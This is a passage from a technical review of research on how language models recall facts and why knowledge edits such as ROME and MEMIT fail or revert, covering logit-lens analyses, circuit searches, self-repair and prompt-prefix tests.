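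Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to see what the last relation token contains. For each relation, they collected 200 typical answers from Wikidata and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked words at each layer were on the list. In GPT-2 XL, this number rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. For a prompt ending in "is a native speaker of", the top words included "color" and "flu" at layer 15, and "Arabic", "Sanskrit", "Hindi" and "Italian" at layer 35.

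Blocking MLP outputs at this position reduced the share much more than blocking attention did. This fits the finding that MLP layers in Pythia promote many possible answers at the final position.

The researchers also propose that the model extracts the correct answer from this collection of typical answers. They note that the correct answer was on the list for 68% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 83% in GPT-J. Its average rank rose through the layers along with the share of typical answers, with a correlation of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 0.73 in GPT-J. The correlation is weak evidence for the proposal, because any two quantities that rise steadily across the layers will correlate strongly. The model also cannot determine which language a particular person speaks from a list of languages alone, so that information has to come from the subject.

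### Editing at the last relation token

The same team built an editing method, RETS, based on this position. They wanted to prevent a side effect of ROME, where editing one fact about a subject also changes other facts about it. After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL named Shanghai Shenhua as his football club. After RETS made the same change, the model still answered "FC Barcelona".

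Subject heads could plausibly explain ROME's error. They extract facts about the subject whatever relation the prompt is about, so they can bring Chinese associations into the answer to a question about football. The error is also common. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested ROME edits in GPT-J with questions about other relations of the edited subject. On these questions, the edited model gave the new answer an average probability of 48.4% and the true answer 3.3%.

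RETS changes the output matrix of one MLP layer, as ROME does, but higher up: layer 36 in GPT-2 XL and layer 18 in GPT-J. Its key k∗ comes from the last relation token, where the vector can contain information about both the relation and the subject. The update has nearly the same form as ROME's:

Ŵ = W + Λ((C + K_pK_pᵀ)⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

The extra matrix K_p holds keys from the same position in 20,000 prompts with different subjects. Including it makes the edit less likely to change the answers for those subjects.

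The table gives the scores in GPT-2 XL. Relation specificity is measured on questions about other relations of the edited subject. It is the share of these questions on which the model's earlier answer remains more likely than the new one. PMET, a method related to ROME, takes attention outputs into account when computing the edit but changes only MLP weights.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity for other subjects | Relation specificity |
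|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 94.3 | 76.0 | 47.6 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without K_p | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

RETS scores 37 points higher than ROME and 31 higher than PMET on relation specificity. Its lead over MEMIT is smaller, at 79.3 to 61.3 in a separate test on 1,000 facts. But its generalization is 25 points lower than ROME's, specificity for other subjects falls by 7 points, and the generated text becomes less fluent. The method also handles only one fact at a time.

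The fall in generalization is the most relevant to reversion. On CounterFact, a paraphrase counts as a failure when the new answer is no more likely than the original. This happened on 28.5% of paraphrases after RETS and 3.6% after ROME. Moving the edit to the relation's last token protects other facts about the subject, but makes the edit less likely to hold when the prompt is reworded.

The keys help explain both problems. At the last relation token, keys from prompts about different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, which makes it hard to confine the correction to one subject. For paraphrases the similarity was only 0.39, so the correction often fails to take full effect when the wording changes. Using a key from the last subject token roughly reverses this, making the correction easier to confine to one subject and more likely to work when the wording changes.

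Liu and colleagues take the success of RETS as support for their account of recall. It shows that a change at this position can control the answer. But the optimisation only has to find a vector that leads to the new answer, and it can do that at a late layer of the final position whether or not that layer stored the original fact. Without K_p, specificity for other subjects drops to 35.1, so a large part of the change at this position applies to the relation in general.

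### Editing the relation instead of the answer

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, asked whether an edit still holds when the model is asked for a different part of the fact. An ordinary edit changes the answer to "What is the twin city of Lyon?" from Beirut to Manila. Their relation-side edit instead makes the model complete "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city". Both edits express the same fact, so a model that stored it in one general form should answer both prompts correctly after either edit.

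ROME did not achieve this in GPT-2 XL. After a relation-side edit, the model passed 99.99% of the tests that asked for the relation but only 27.92% of those that asked for the city or other answer, compared with about 21% for the unedited model.

Transfer in the other direction had a higher pass rate, but the differences in probability were very small. After an ordinary ROME edit, the model passed 99.93% of the ordinary tests and 96.12% of the relation tests. On the relation tests, however, the desired output was on average only 0.17 percentage points more probable than the undesired one, compared with 86.7 after a relation-side edit.

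Wei and colleagues also traced the relation tokens and found strong effects in attention layers 10 to 20. They conclude that models store knowledge about relations partly in attention, and that editing methods fail on the relation side because they change only MLP layers. The tracing doesn't establish this, because attention layers would also have a strong effect if they only moved information about the relation to where the model uses it. Another limitation is that they measured the probability of the relation, not of an answer such as "Beirut".

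The edit may also have failed to transfer because naming the relation between two cities depends on different components from naming the second city. Chughtai and colleagues describe recall as one-directional, with heads that map a subject to an answer but not the reverse. If the two tasks do use different components, an edit could fail to transfer even if the model had no second copy of the original fact in its attention weights.

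### Typical answers and stored facts

The claim that the relation suggests typical answers is easy to confuse with the claim that the relation route stores the specific fact. In the first case, "discovered" makes "radium" more likely, along with other things that people discover. In the second, processing "discovered" would supply "radium" for Marie Curie in particular. That would be a much greater problem for editing, because the original answer would have a specific source outside the edited subject vector.

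There is good evidence for the first claim, including the relation heads in Pythia, the similar heads in GPT-2 XL and the build-up of typical answers at the final position. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to single neurons in two Llama-2 models. It looks for neurons that respond to a relation across many facts, and finds that some of them also interfere when the model processes other relations.

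Other findings show only that a model represents the relation. Popovič and Färber trained a simple classifier to identify which of five relations a text expressed. The classifier was right about 90% of the time in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models when it used the outputs of individual attention heads just before the answer, but only about 65% of the time when it used just the part of those outputs that came from the subject's last token. Most of the information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the text, but the classifier never had to identify the answer.

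Chughtai and colleagues tested the second claim by keeping the relation the same and changing the subject. They swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes. On average, Pythia-2.8b's performance did not fall, so these heads were not supplying facts about individual athletes.

In the larger Pythia-6.9b, by contrast, one head in layer 26 drew on the relation tokens but promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete. The facts about each athlete had come from the subject and reached the head through the relation tokens.

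This indirect route could preserve an original answer without a second stored copy. ROME edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18, so a relation token that draws on the subject at or below that layer receives information the edit hasn't changed, which heads in higher layers can then use. Whether this is enough to bring back "radium" depends on how much of the fact the subject's vector contains before the edited MLP, which neither Pythia experiment measured.

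## Circuit searches: how many layers and routes one fact uses

Adding up contributions shows which heads and MLP layers support an answer, but not how many the model needs to produce it. Circuit searches test this by removing as much of the model as possible while it still answers correctly. If several sets of components can each produce "radium", an edit that changes one set may leave another intact.

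Some circuit searches cut individual connections between attention heads and MLP layers, while others skip whole layers only at the subject's tokens.

### Cutting connections one at a time

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the input embeddings, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. The residual stream is a sum, so the input to each component contains a separate term from every earlier component. Each term is a connection in the graph, and setting it to zero cuts that connection but leaves the earlier component's other connections in place.

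For each connection e, the researchers calculated

S(e) = log P(answer) − log P(answer without e)

If S(e) fell below a threshold, the search removed the connection permanently and moved to the next. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. At 0.01, the search removes any connection whose removal lowers the answer's probability by less than about 1% of its value. The remaining connections form the knowledge circuit.

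They built one circuit for each type of fact, using facts that the model mostly knew, and then ran the model with only that circuit. The score is the share of prompts for which the correct answer was among the ten highest-ranked words. These are the results for GPT-2 Medium:

| Type of fact | Connections kept | Full model, search prompts | Circuit, search prompts | Full model, new prompts | Circuit, new prompts |
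|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Average of all 14 types | 334 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuits contain less than 10% of the graph and keep over 70% of the model's performance on the search prompts. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on new prompts.

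On new prompts, some circuits did better than the full model. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components had been adding noise. The search method also makes this result more likely, because it removes every connection that lowers the answer's probability (those with negative S(e)). A top-ten score is easy to reach when a type of fact has few possible answers. A circuit that ranks common languages highly will often include the right one, whatever the country, so the 0.75 for languages may partly reflect the typical answers that relation heads promote.

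### Heads in the circuits

The circuits contain relation heads and mixed heads similar to those Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. They also contain mover heads, which carry information from the subject to the final position.

Given the prompt "The official language of France is", a mover head in layer 14 attends to "France", and its output already favours "French". A relation head in the same layer promotes words such as "language". Both heads feed the MLP in layer 17, after which "French" ranks first. Heads in layers 18 and 20 then raise its probability further.

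Removing a mover head made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, so the model still gave a language but no longer matched it to the country. Removing a relation head made "a" and "that" more likely.

Several types of fact share the same heads. One head in layer 21 appears in the circuits for a city's country, a country's language and the birthplace that a name suggests. Such heads are hard to edit, since changing one to correct a single fact could disturb many others.

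### Circuits after an edit

Yao and colleagues then edited the model and searched for the circuit again. They compared ROME with FT-M, a method that fine-tunes one MLP layer on the new answer. In their main example, the edit makes the model complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel".

Before the edit, a mover head in layer 15 attended to "Controller" and promoted that same word. After the ROME edit, the head promoted "Intel", which became the top-ranked word by layer 15. With FT-M at layer 0, by contrast, the edited MLP layer alone gave "Intel" a logit above 10, and "Intel" ranked first immediately. In edits at layers 6, 12 and 18, the new answer again rose sharply at the edited layer with FT-M, but with ROME it did not rise sharply until a few layers later.

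The unedited heads that deliver ROME's new answer can also deliver it on prompts where it is wrong. After either edit, the model completed "Windows server is created by" with "Intel". On two-step questions, a mover head extracted the new answer when a further fact was needed.

Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may add signals to the circuit without changing the stored knowledge. The change in the mover head supports the idea of an added signal. However, the Intel example cannot show that an original fact survived, because the unedited model gave "Intel" almost no probability and repeated "Controller", with no sign of an original answer that the edit could have overwritten or preserved. Based on measurements inside edited models, Holmov and colleagues later made the stronger claim that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact without erasing it.

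Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for inspecting edits, and use the logit lens on GPT-2 XL with the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, a word linked to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24. They conclude that the model processes the edited fact differently from one it learned in training. The earlier appearance of "Germany" fits the idea of a strong added signal, but this is a single example, and such a signal could appear early whether or not the original fact was still there.

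### Backup components and self-repair

A circuit search can leave out components that might bring back an original answer. Suppose two attention heads each supply enough support for the answer "radium" on their own. Cutting off the first barely changes the output because the second still works, so the search removes the first. The second head is now essential, so the search keeps it. Testing the heads in the opposite order would have kept the first instead.

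Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much circuits vary, using the same search algorithm as Yao and colleagues. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the words were and repeated each search three times with new prompts. The circuits' connections differed even between repeats, but in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

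The amount of variation may differ between copying a word and recalling a fact. Still, some connections might change even if the researchers repeated the search on an unedited model, so the edit may not have caused every difference between the circuits found before and after it.

Later layers can also adjust when researchers remove a component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a 32-layer model, Chinchilla 7B, on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output at the final position with outputs from other prompts, then compared each later layer's contribution to the answer's logit before and after the change.

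In one example, disrupting attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

If a layer contributes D to the answer and later layers restore a fraction r of the loss, removing the layer lowers the logit by only

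(1 − r)D

With r = 0.7, a layer that contributes 1.0 appears to contribute 0.3. A search that removes components with small effects can therefore discard one that matters in normal use. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair while working towards an automated search of this kind and warn that it complicates the results.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found the same behaviour in several model families after removing single heads. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

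McGrath and colleagues' experiment shows that layers which contribute little in a normal run can contribute more when an earlier component is disrupted. It does not establish that this self-repair brings back original answers after an edit. The disrupted component supported the model's own answer, but a successful edit also adds strong support for a different answer, and later layers may strengthen that one instead.

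Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that during normal runs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. This reversal was clearest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where most edits are made.

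The layer above an edit might therefore cancel part of the correction. ROME already accounts for this on the original prompt when it chooses the new value, but the cancellation could be stronger in a different context. Patrawala and colleagues found about one more reversal per token for every 1,000 tokens of context, which might contribute to reversion in long prompts. But the layer reverses some directions of the vector and reinforces others, and they did not test directions that an edit had written. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so these reversals cannot explain why edits fail in that model.

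Some components have no backup. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed attention heads until accuracy on simple facts had fallen by 80%. This took between 4 and 135 heads in the Pythia models, but only one in each of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, where several heads share part of their weights. The critical head was in the first layer, which was also essential for an unrelated name-tracking task, so it probably supports general processing rather than storing particular facts. The two model families received prompts in different formats, which weakens the comparison.

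### How many layers the subject needs

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers must process the subject's tokens before the model can answer correctly. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". The models were LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Layer numbers start at 0.

The first step is locking. The researchers took the vectors at the subject's tokens after some layer ℓ and copied them into all the layers above:

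O(subject, ℓ + k) ← O(subject, ℓ), for every k > 0

Here O(subject, ℓ) is the output of layer ℓ at the subject's tokens. From that layer on, the subject's vectors stay the same, but the other tokens still pass through every layer and can attend to the subject. The subject needs no more processing after the earliest layer at which the model keeps answering "German".

On average, this happened at layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or 20 layers. This is consistent with the finding that attention extracts the answer in the upper layers, because heads there can extract "German" from a vector that stopped changing much earlier.

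The second step finds out which of the lower layers are necessary. It uses another prompt of the same form with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which leads to "English". The search works as follows:

1. Start with the embeddings of "Angela Merkel", before any layer has processed them.
2. Feed them directly into a higher layer, and fill the skipped layers with the vectors for "Bill Gates".
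3. Find the highest layer for which the model still answers "German", and keep that layer.
4. Repeat from the output of that layer until the subject needs no more processing.

In the paper's illustration, jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". From layer 4, the search can jump to layer 8. Filling the skipped layers with Bill Gates's vectors keeps other tokens from picking up information about Angela Merkel there.

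The result is a minimal path, meaning a set of layers where removing any one loses the answer. The usual or "primary" path averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embeddings as one step. It skipped at least one layer for 33.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen. A fact therefore typically needs several layers, but not always neighbouring ones.

### Alternative paths

The search for a primary path cannot go beyond the layer that locking identified. Hochman and colleagues then lifted this limit and searched again, so that the path could end at any layer:

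| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer, primary path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer, alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average steps, primary path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average steps, alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

A hybrid path joins the early steps of the primary path to the later steps of the alternative one. Hybrids worked for about a third of prompts, so the model can sometimes switch from one sequence of layers to another partway through. Layers in the two paths do not always correspond one to one, and several layers in one path may do what a single layer does in the other.

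The 80.1% of facts with an alternative path may include many whose two paths overlap, because an alternative only has to differ from the primary path in some way. On average, the alternatives are longer and reach much deeper into the model. There may be more of them than the search found, because it always takes the largest possible jump and misses other combinations.

Each step in a path is a whole layer, including its attention heads and its MLP, so the search cannot show whether attention heads or MLPs supply the answer along an alternative path.

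Another test does point to a role for attention. The researchers kept the final vector for Angela Merkel in all layers above the path, but used Bill Gates's vectors in the layers below. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of its primary paths and 76.6% of its alternative paths. In these cases, the final vector was not enough, and the model also had to move information from the subject to other tokens at an earlier layer.

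The researchers tested the layers of each path separately. In 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 80.6% of its alternative paths, at least one layer had to pass information to later tokens through attention. About 15% of all paths in both models needed this transfer as early as layer 0.

An edit to a later layer would leave this early information unchanged, as with the indirect route in Pythia-6.9B. Hochman and colleagues did not identify what the information contains. It could be part of the answer or just the subject's name.

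### Where edits fall on these paths

MEMIT and AlphaEdit commonly edit layers 4 to 8 in the models that Hochman and colleagues studied. *SCAN* (2026) lists these layers for both methods in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and *AlphaEdit* (2024) used the same range in Llama 3 8B. But *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) found that layer 1 worked best for single edits in Llama 3.

Comparing these layers with the paths is an inference from separate studies, and Hochman and colleagues did not edit any facts. LLaMA's primary path ends at layer 4.6 on average, near the bottom of the edited range. For many facts, the subject's vector would then be sufficient for the original answer before it reached most of the layers MEMIT edits, so the edit would have to override information already present. Alternative paths end at layer 13.9 on average, about six layers above the highest edited layer,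 so some of the layers that can help produce the original answer remain unedited. In Qwen, the primary path ends near the top of the edited range and the alternative path about ten layers above it.

In the experiment, the researchers fed the subject's original embeddings into the alternative path and deliberately skipped layers, so the result doesn't mean that the model can simply bypass an edit. In a normal run, the layers above an edit receive a vector that already contains the correction. They can add support for the original answer only if enough of the original information remains in that vector or reaches them through other tokens.

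Hochman and colleagues also offer an explanation for why edits work. Recall requires several steps, so an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even if the fact is not located there. This could help explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to the best layer for an edit.

### Whether normal runs use the alternative paths

Hochman and colleagues concede that their alternative paths appear only under intervention. They do not know whether the model uses the deeper layers to process the subject in a normal run or these paths are leftovers from training. The locking result suggests that the model usually doesn't need these paths, since the subject's vector was already sufficient at layer 4.6 in LLaMA.

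The depth of the alternative paths also depends on how the researchers fill the skipped layers. In a second version of the search, they used the path's own most recent vector instead of Bill Gates's vectors. The alternative paths then ended at layer 17.7 rather than 13.9 in LLaMA, and at layer 20.9 rather than 18.1 in Qwen. The use of LLaMA's layers 27 to 30 rose from 1–3% to 9–15%. The number of steps barely changed.

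The researchers suggest that conflicting information about Bill Gates makes the model select "German" at an earlier layer, and that without this conflict, a search biased toward large jumps places the necessary steps in later layers. Layer 13.9 therefore doesn't mark a second copy of the fact, and the six-layer gap above the usual edits is only approximate.

However, an edit is also an intervention. It changes the subject's vector in the layers where the primary path normally ends, so an edited model might depend on deeper layers that are unnecessary in an unedited model. To test this, researchers could edit a fact, find a prompt on which the original answer returns, and run the same search on the edited model.

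## Prompt tests: when edited models return to the original answer

Circuit searches on unedited models can show where an original answer might survive an edit, but not whether it returns. Xie and colleagues looked for cases where the original answer returns when text is added before a prompt on which the edit had worked. In their opening example, an edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct completes "The President of the United States is" with the new answer, "Donald Trump". If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model gives the original answer, "Joe Biden".

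They call an edit superficial when the edited model returns to the original answer, and they traced the effect to a few attention heads in the upper layers. No other experiment on edited models has linked reversion to particular heads so directly. But the added text usually contains the original answer, so the heads could be copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it.

### Three prefixes and seven methods

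The study used three kinds of prefix. For the edit from radium to krypton, they would look like this:

- **Summary:** up to three sentences from Wikipedia about radium.
- **Repetition:** the word "radium" several times in a row.
- **Question:** "Did Marie Curie discover radium?"

The ordinary prompt, "Marie Curie discovered", follows the prefix. The facts came from CounterFact and zsRE, and the models were LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The seven editing methods were plain fine-tuning, MEND (which trains a second network to produce the weight changes), ROME, its revision r-ROME, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. There are no MEND results for the 14B model.

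The table gives the share of CounterFact test prompts on which the edited LLaMA3 model gave the original answer:

| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.45% | 30.68% | 29.07% |
| MEND | 35.16% | 34.47% | 33.73% |
| ROME | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% |
| r-ROME | 54.95% | 64.39% | 40.48% |
| MEMIT | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
| PMET | 70.33% | 66.67% | 39.29% |
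| AlphaEdit | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |

Without a prefix, every method passed the standard efficacy test on at least 94.9% of the same edits. PMET's high rates are notable because the method accounts for attention outputs when it computes an edit.

The methods rank differently in the other models. With the Wikipedia summary, the 7B Qwen model edited with MEMIT reverted on 34.52% of prompts, a lower rate than with ROME, PMET or AlphaEdit. The 14B model edited with MEMIT reverted on 74.21%, a higher rate than with ROME or AlphaEdit. The strongest prefix also varies by model. With ROME, the question had the least effect of the three prefixes in LLaMA3 but the most in the 14B Qwen model.

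A prefix can also break an edit without restoring the original answer. After MEMIT edits to zsRE facts in the 14B model, the summary made the original answer more probable than the new one on 95.45% of prompts, yet the model gave the original answer on only 31.82%. On most of the other prompts, it must have given neither answer.

### How selection affects the rates

Xie and colleagues built the test set from failures, so these percentages don't measure how often edits fail in general. They started with facts that the unedited model recalled correctly, edited each one with ROME, tried the prefixes, and kept only the prompts that brought back the original answer. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND, then merged the three collections.

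ROME's rate is below 100% because the merged set includes prompts that reverted only under MEMIT or MEND. The rates for the summary prefix in LLaMA3 are all multiples of 1/91, up to rounding. This suggests a set of 91 prompts, 50 of which reverted under ROME. If those 91 came from 1,000 attempts, ROME's rate across all attempts would be 5%. The dataset statistics list only the prompts the researchers kept, not how many they tried, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

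Selection also affects comparisons between methods, because it tends to raise the reversion rates of ROME, MEMIT and MEND, whose failures determined what went into the set. PMET and AlphaEdit had no such disadvantage, but in LLaMA3 they reverted more often than those three methods with both the summary and the repetition. This is reasonable evidence that neither PMET nor AlphaEdit solves the problem in that model.

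### Weaker build-up of the new answer at the subject

To find out where a prefix has its effect, the researchers ran each edited model twice, on the plain prompt and on the prompt with the prefix. They then replaced one vector in the plain run with the vector for the same token in the prefixed run:

h(l, plain) ← h(l, prefixed)

Here h(l) is the residual stream vector after layer l. At the last subject token, the replacement mattered mainly in the lower layers. It made the new answer less likely, but the original answer did not become more likely than the new one.

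The prefix could do this in two ways. It could add information about the original answer at the subject, or it could hold back the build-up of the new one. To find out which, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last subject token and calculated

inhibition score = −log P(new answer | h(l))

A higher score means the vector favours the new answer less. In roughly layers 5 to 15 of LLaMA3, the score was higher with the prefix. The original answer consistently ranked below the new one in the lower layers, so there was little sign of it building up at the subject.

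The reason could be a weaker key match. The subject's tokens can attend to everything before them, so a prefix changes the key that enters the edited MLP layer. Xie and colleagues did not measure the keys, but that explanation would fit the weaker matches that Yan and colleagues found in long contexts.

### Late heads that add the original answer

At the final position, the same replacement had its largest effect in the upper layers, where the original answer did overtake the new one. The researchers compared each component's input with its output. Under the logit lens, MLP layers consistently lowered the original answer's probability, while some late attention layers, such as layer 27 in LLaMA3, raised it sharply.

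When they set the output of these attention layers to zero in the prefixed run and repeated the replacement, the original answer no longer overtook the new one. They then examined single heads and removed every head whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the original answer a probability above 0.1. The table shows the average probabilities on prompts with a prefix:

| Model and method | Original answer, all heads | Original answer, heads removed | New answer, all heads | New answer, heads removed |
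|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B, ROME | 57.17% | 35.58% | 16.49% | 20.71% |
| LLaMA3 8B, MEMIT | 56.90% | 37.36% | 15.68% | 18.38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 57.83% | 36.52% | 11.84% | 17.57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 57.54% | 32.40% | 12.21% | 26.08% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ROME | 55.71% | 39.99% | 13.99% | 21.40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MEMIT | 55.03% | 37.25% | 13.79% | 22.24% |

Removing the heads lowered the original answer's probability by 16 to 25 percentage points in all six cases, but the original answer remained more likely than the new one. With ROME in LLaMA3, the original answer's probability fell by 21.6 points and the new answer's rose by only 4.2, so most of the lost probability went to other words.

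Several things could explain what remains. Heads below the 0.1 threshold may add smaller amounts of support for the original answer. Relation tokens and late MLP layers may support it too, and later layers may compensate for the removed heads. Some of the removed heads may also have helped produce the new answer.

A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers chose heads because they promoted the original answer, so removing them should reduce support for that answer almost by construction. They compared the result with the intact model but not with a model missing the same number of randomly chosen late heads, a control that Elhelo and Geva used in their study of unedited models. The result shows that these heads contribute to the original answer on these prompts, but not where they get it.

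### Singular vectors in the heads

The next step was to look for the original answer in the weights of the heads. Singular value decomposition splits a head's output matrix W_O into a sum of simple parts:

W_O = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

If x is the vector that enters this matrix, the head's output is

z = W_O x = Σ_i λ_i u_i, where λ_i = σ_i v_iᵀ x

Each u_i (a left singular vector) is a fixed direction that the head can write to the residual stream, and the input determines how much of each direction it writes. For each prompt, Xie and colleagues removed one direction at a time and used the logit lens to measure how far the original answer's probability fell. They then kept the 5% or 10% of directions with the largest effect and decoded their sum.

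For head 20 in layer 27 of LLaMA3, edited with ROME, the original answer was among the five highest-ranked words on 64% of the prompts with 5% of the directions kept, and the new answer was among them on 5%. The results varied a good deal between heads. For one in layer 23, the original answer was in the top five on only 6% of prompts.

Removing the directions from the model had a smaller effect than removing whole heads. With ROME in LLaMA3, removing the top 5% lowered the original answer's probability from 61.41% to 52.80%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 48.64%. The new answer's probability rose from 16.12% to 22.65%.

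The evidence does not establish Xie and colleagues' conclusion that these directions encode the original knowledge. They selected the directions for each prompt because those directions raised the original answer, so it isn't surprising that the directions decode to it. A head that copies "radium" from the prefix also has to write a vector that favours "radium", and decomposing its output matrix would reveal the same kind of directions.

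A similar pattern appeared in versions of LLaMA3.2-3B that had each been trained to forget information about a single topic. The test used questions that these models declined to answer on their own but answered when a specially optimised suffix was added. Removing the top 10% of directions lowered the probability of the old answer from 53.95% to 28.97%. The test covered only 50 prompts.

### Copying the answer from the prompt

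Suppose a late head attends both to "radium" in the prefix and to "Curie" in the prompt. Its output then includes

w_radium W_OV x_radium + w_Curie W_OV x_Curie

where each w is an attention weight and each x is the vector at that token. If the support for "radium" comes from the term with x_radium, the head is copying. If it comes from the term with x_Curie, the head is recalling a fact about the subject. The logit lens reads only the sum, and removing the head removes both terms. Blocking attention from the final position to "radium" in the prefix would separate them, but Xie and colleagues did not do this.

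Two studies of unedited models separated copying from recall by using prompts where the two lead to different answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They tested every combination of a country and a wrong capital, nearly 63,000 prompts in all. Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the one in the prompt 26% of the time.

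They then looked for heads that favoured one answer over the other. When they multiplied the value vectors of one "memory head" in layer 15 by −0.7, the share of answers giving the memorised capital fell to 4% and the share giving the capital in the prompt rose to 86%. A negative factor makes the head suppress what it normally promotes, so this shows that the head can control the answer but doesn't measure how much it contributes in a normal run. The head mostly promotes geographical words. On CounterFact prompts, which cover many other subjects, the same change made both kinds of answer less common and invalid answers more common.

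*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the answer in the prompt ("Google") over the memorised answer ("Apple") on 96% of them. Several heads in its upper layers strongly promoted the answer in the prompt, while two others favoured the memorised one.

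All of these heads attended mainly to "Google". The two that favoured "Apple" did so by lowering the score of "Google", not by raising the score of "Apple", so a head can favour a memorised fact without retrieving it. When the researchers multiplied the attention that these two heads gave to "Google" by five, the memorised answer won on about 50% of prompts, up from 4%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that share from 30% to about 50%.

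In both studies, the prompt and the weights favored different answers, so the researchers could tell their effects apart. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the prompt and the weights would both lead to "radium". Their measure also picks out heads whose output makes the original answer likely, and a head that copies the answer from the prefix would easily meet that condition.

### Questions that name both answers

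Including both answers in the prompt can reduce the advantage of copying. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested edited versions of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions that listed the original answer and the new one. They made 1,000 edits with each of three methods: AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. The last two are meant for long sequences of edits.

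| Model | No passage | Passage supporting the original answer | Passage supporting the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often each model chose the new answer. Without a passage, the model edited with AlphaEdit did about as well as when it wrote its own answer (78.0%). RLEdit's success rate fell from 72.5% on written answers to 41.9% when the model chose from a list, and UltraEdit's fell from 58.5% to 37.3%. Edits made with these two methods therefore often failed even though the question included both the new answer and the original. This failure differs somewhat from the one Xie and colleagues studied, because choosing from a list is a different task from completing a sentence.

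With a passage supporting the original answer, AlphaEdit's result fell to 5.9%, lower than the unedited model's. But even the unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when a passage supported it. The model tends to follow whatever passage is in its prompt, so the passage results reflect its use of context more than what an edit left in the weights. Users also often want the model to follow a passage.

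### Prefixes that leave out the original answer

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested prefixes that are only related to the original answer. They built a dataset, CHED, from 21,782 CounterFact facts. For each fact, they used the database Wikidata to find words linked to the subject, the original answer and the new answer. A language model then wrote a short sentence around each word.

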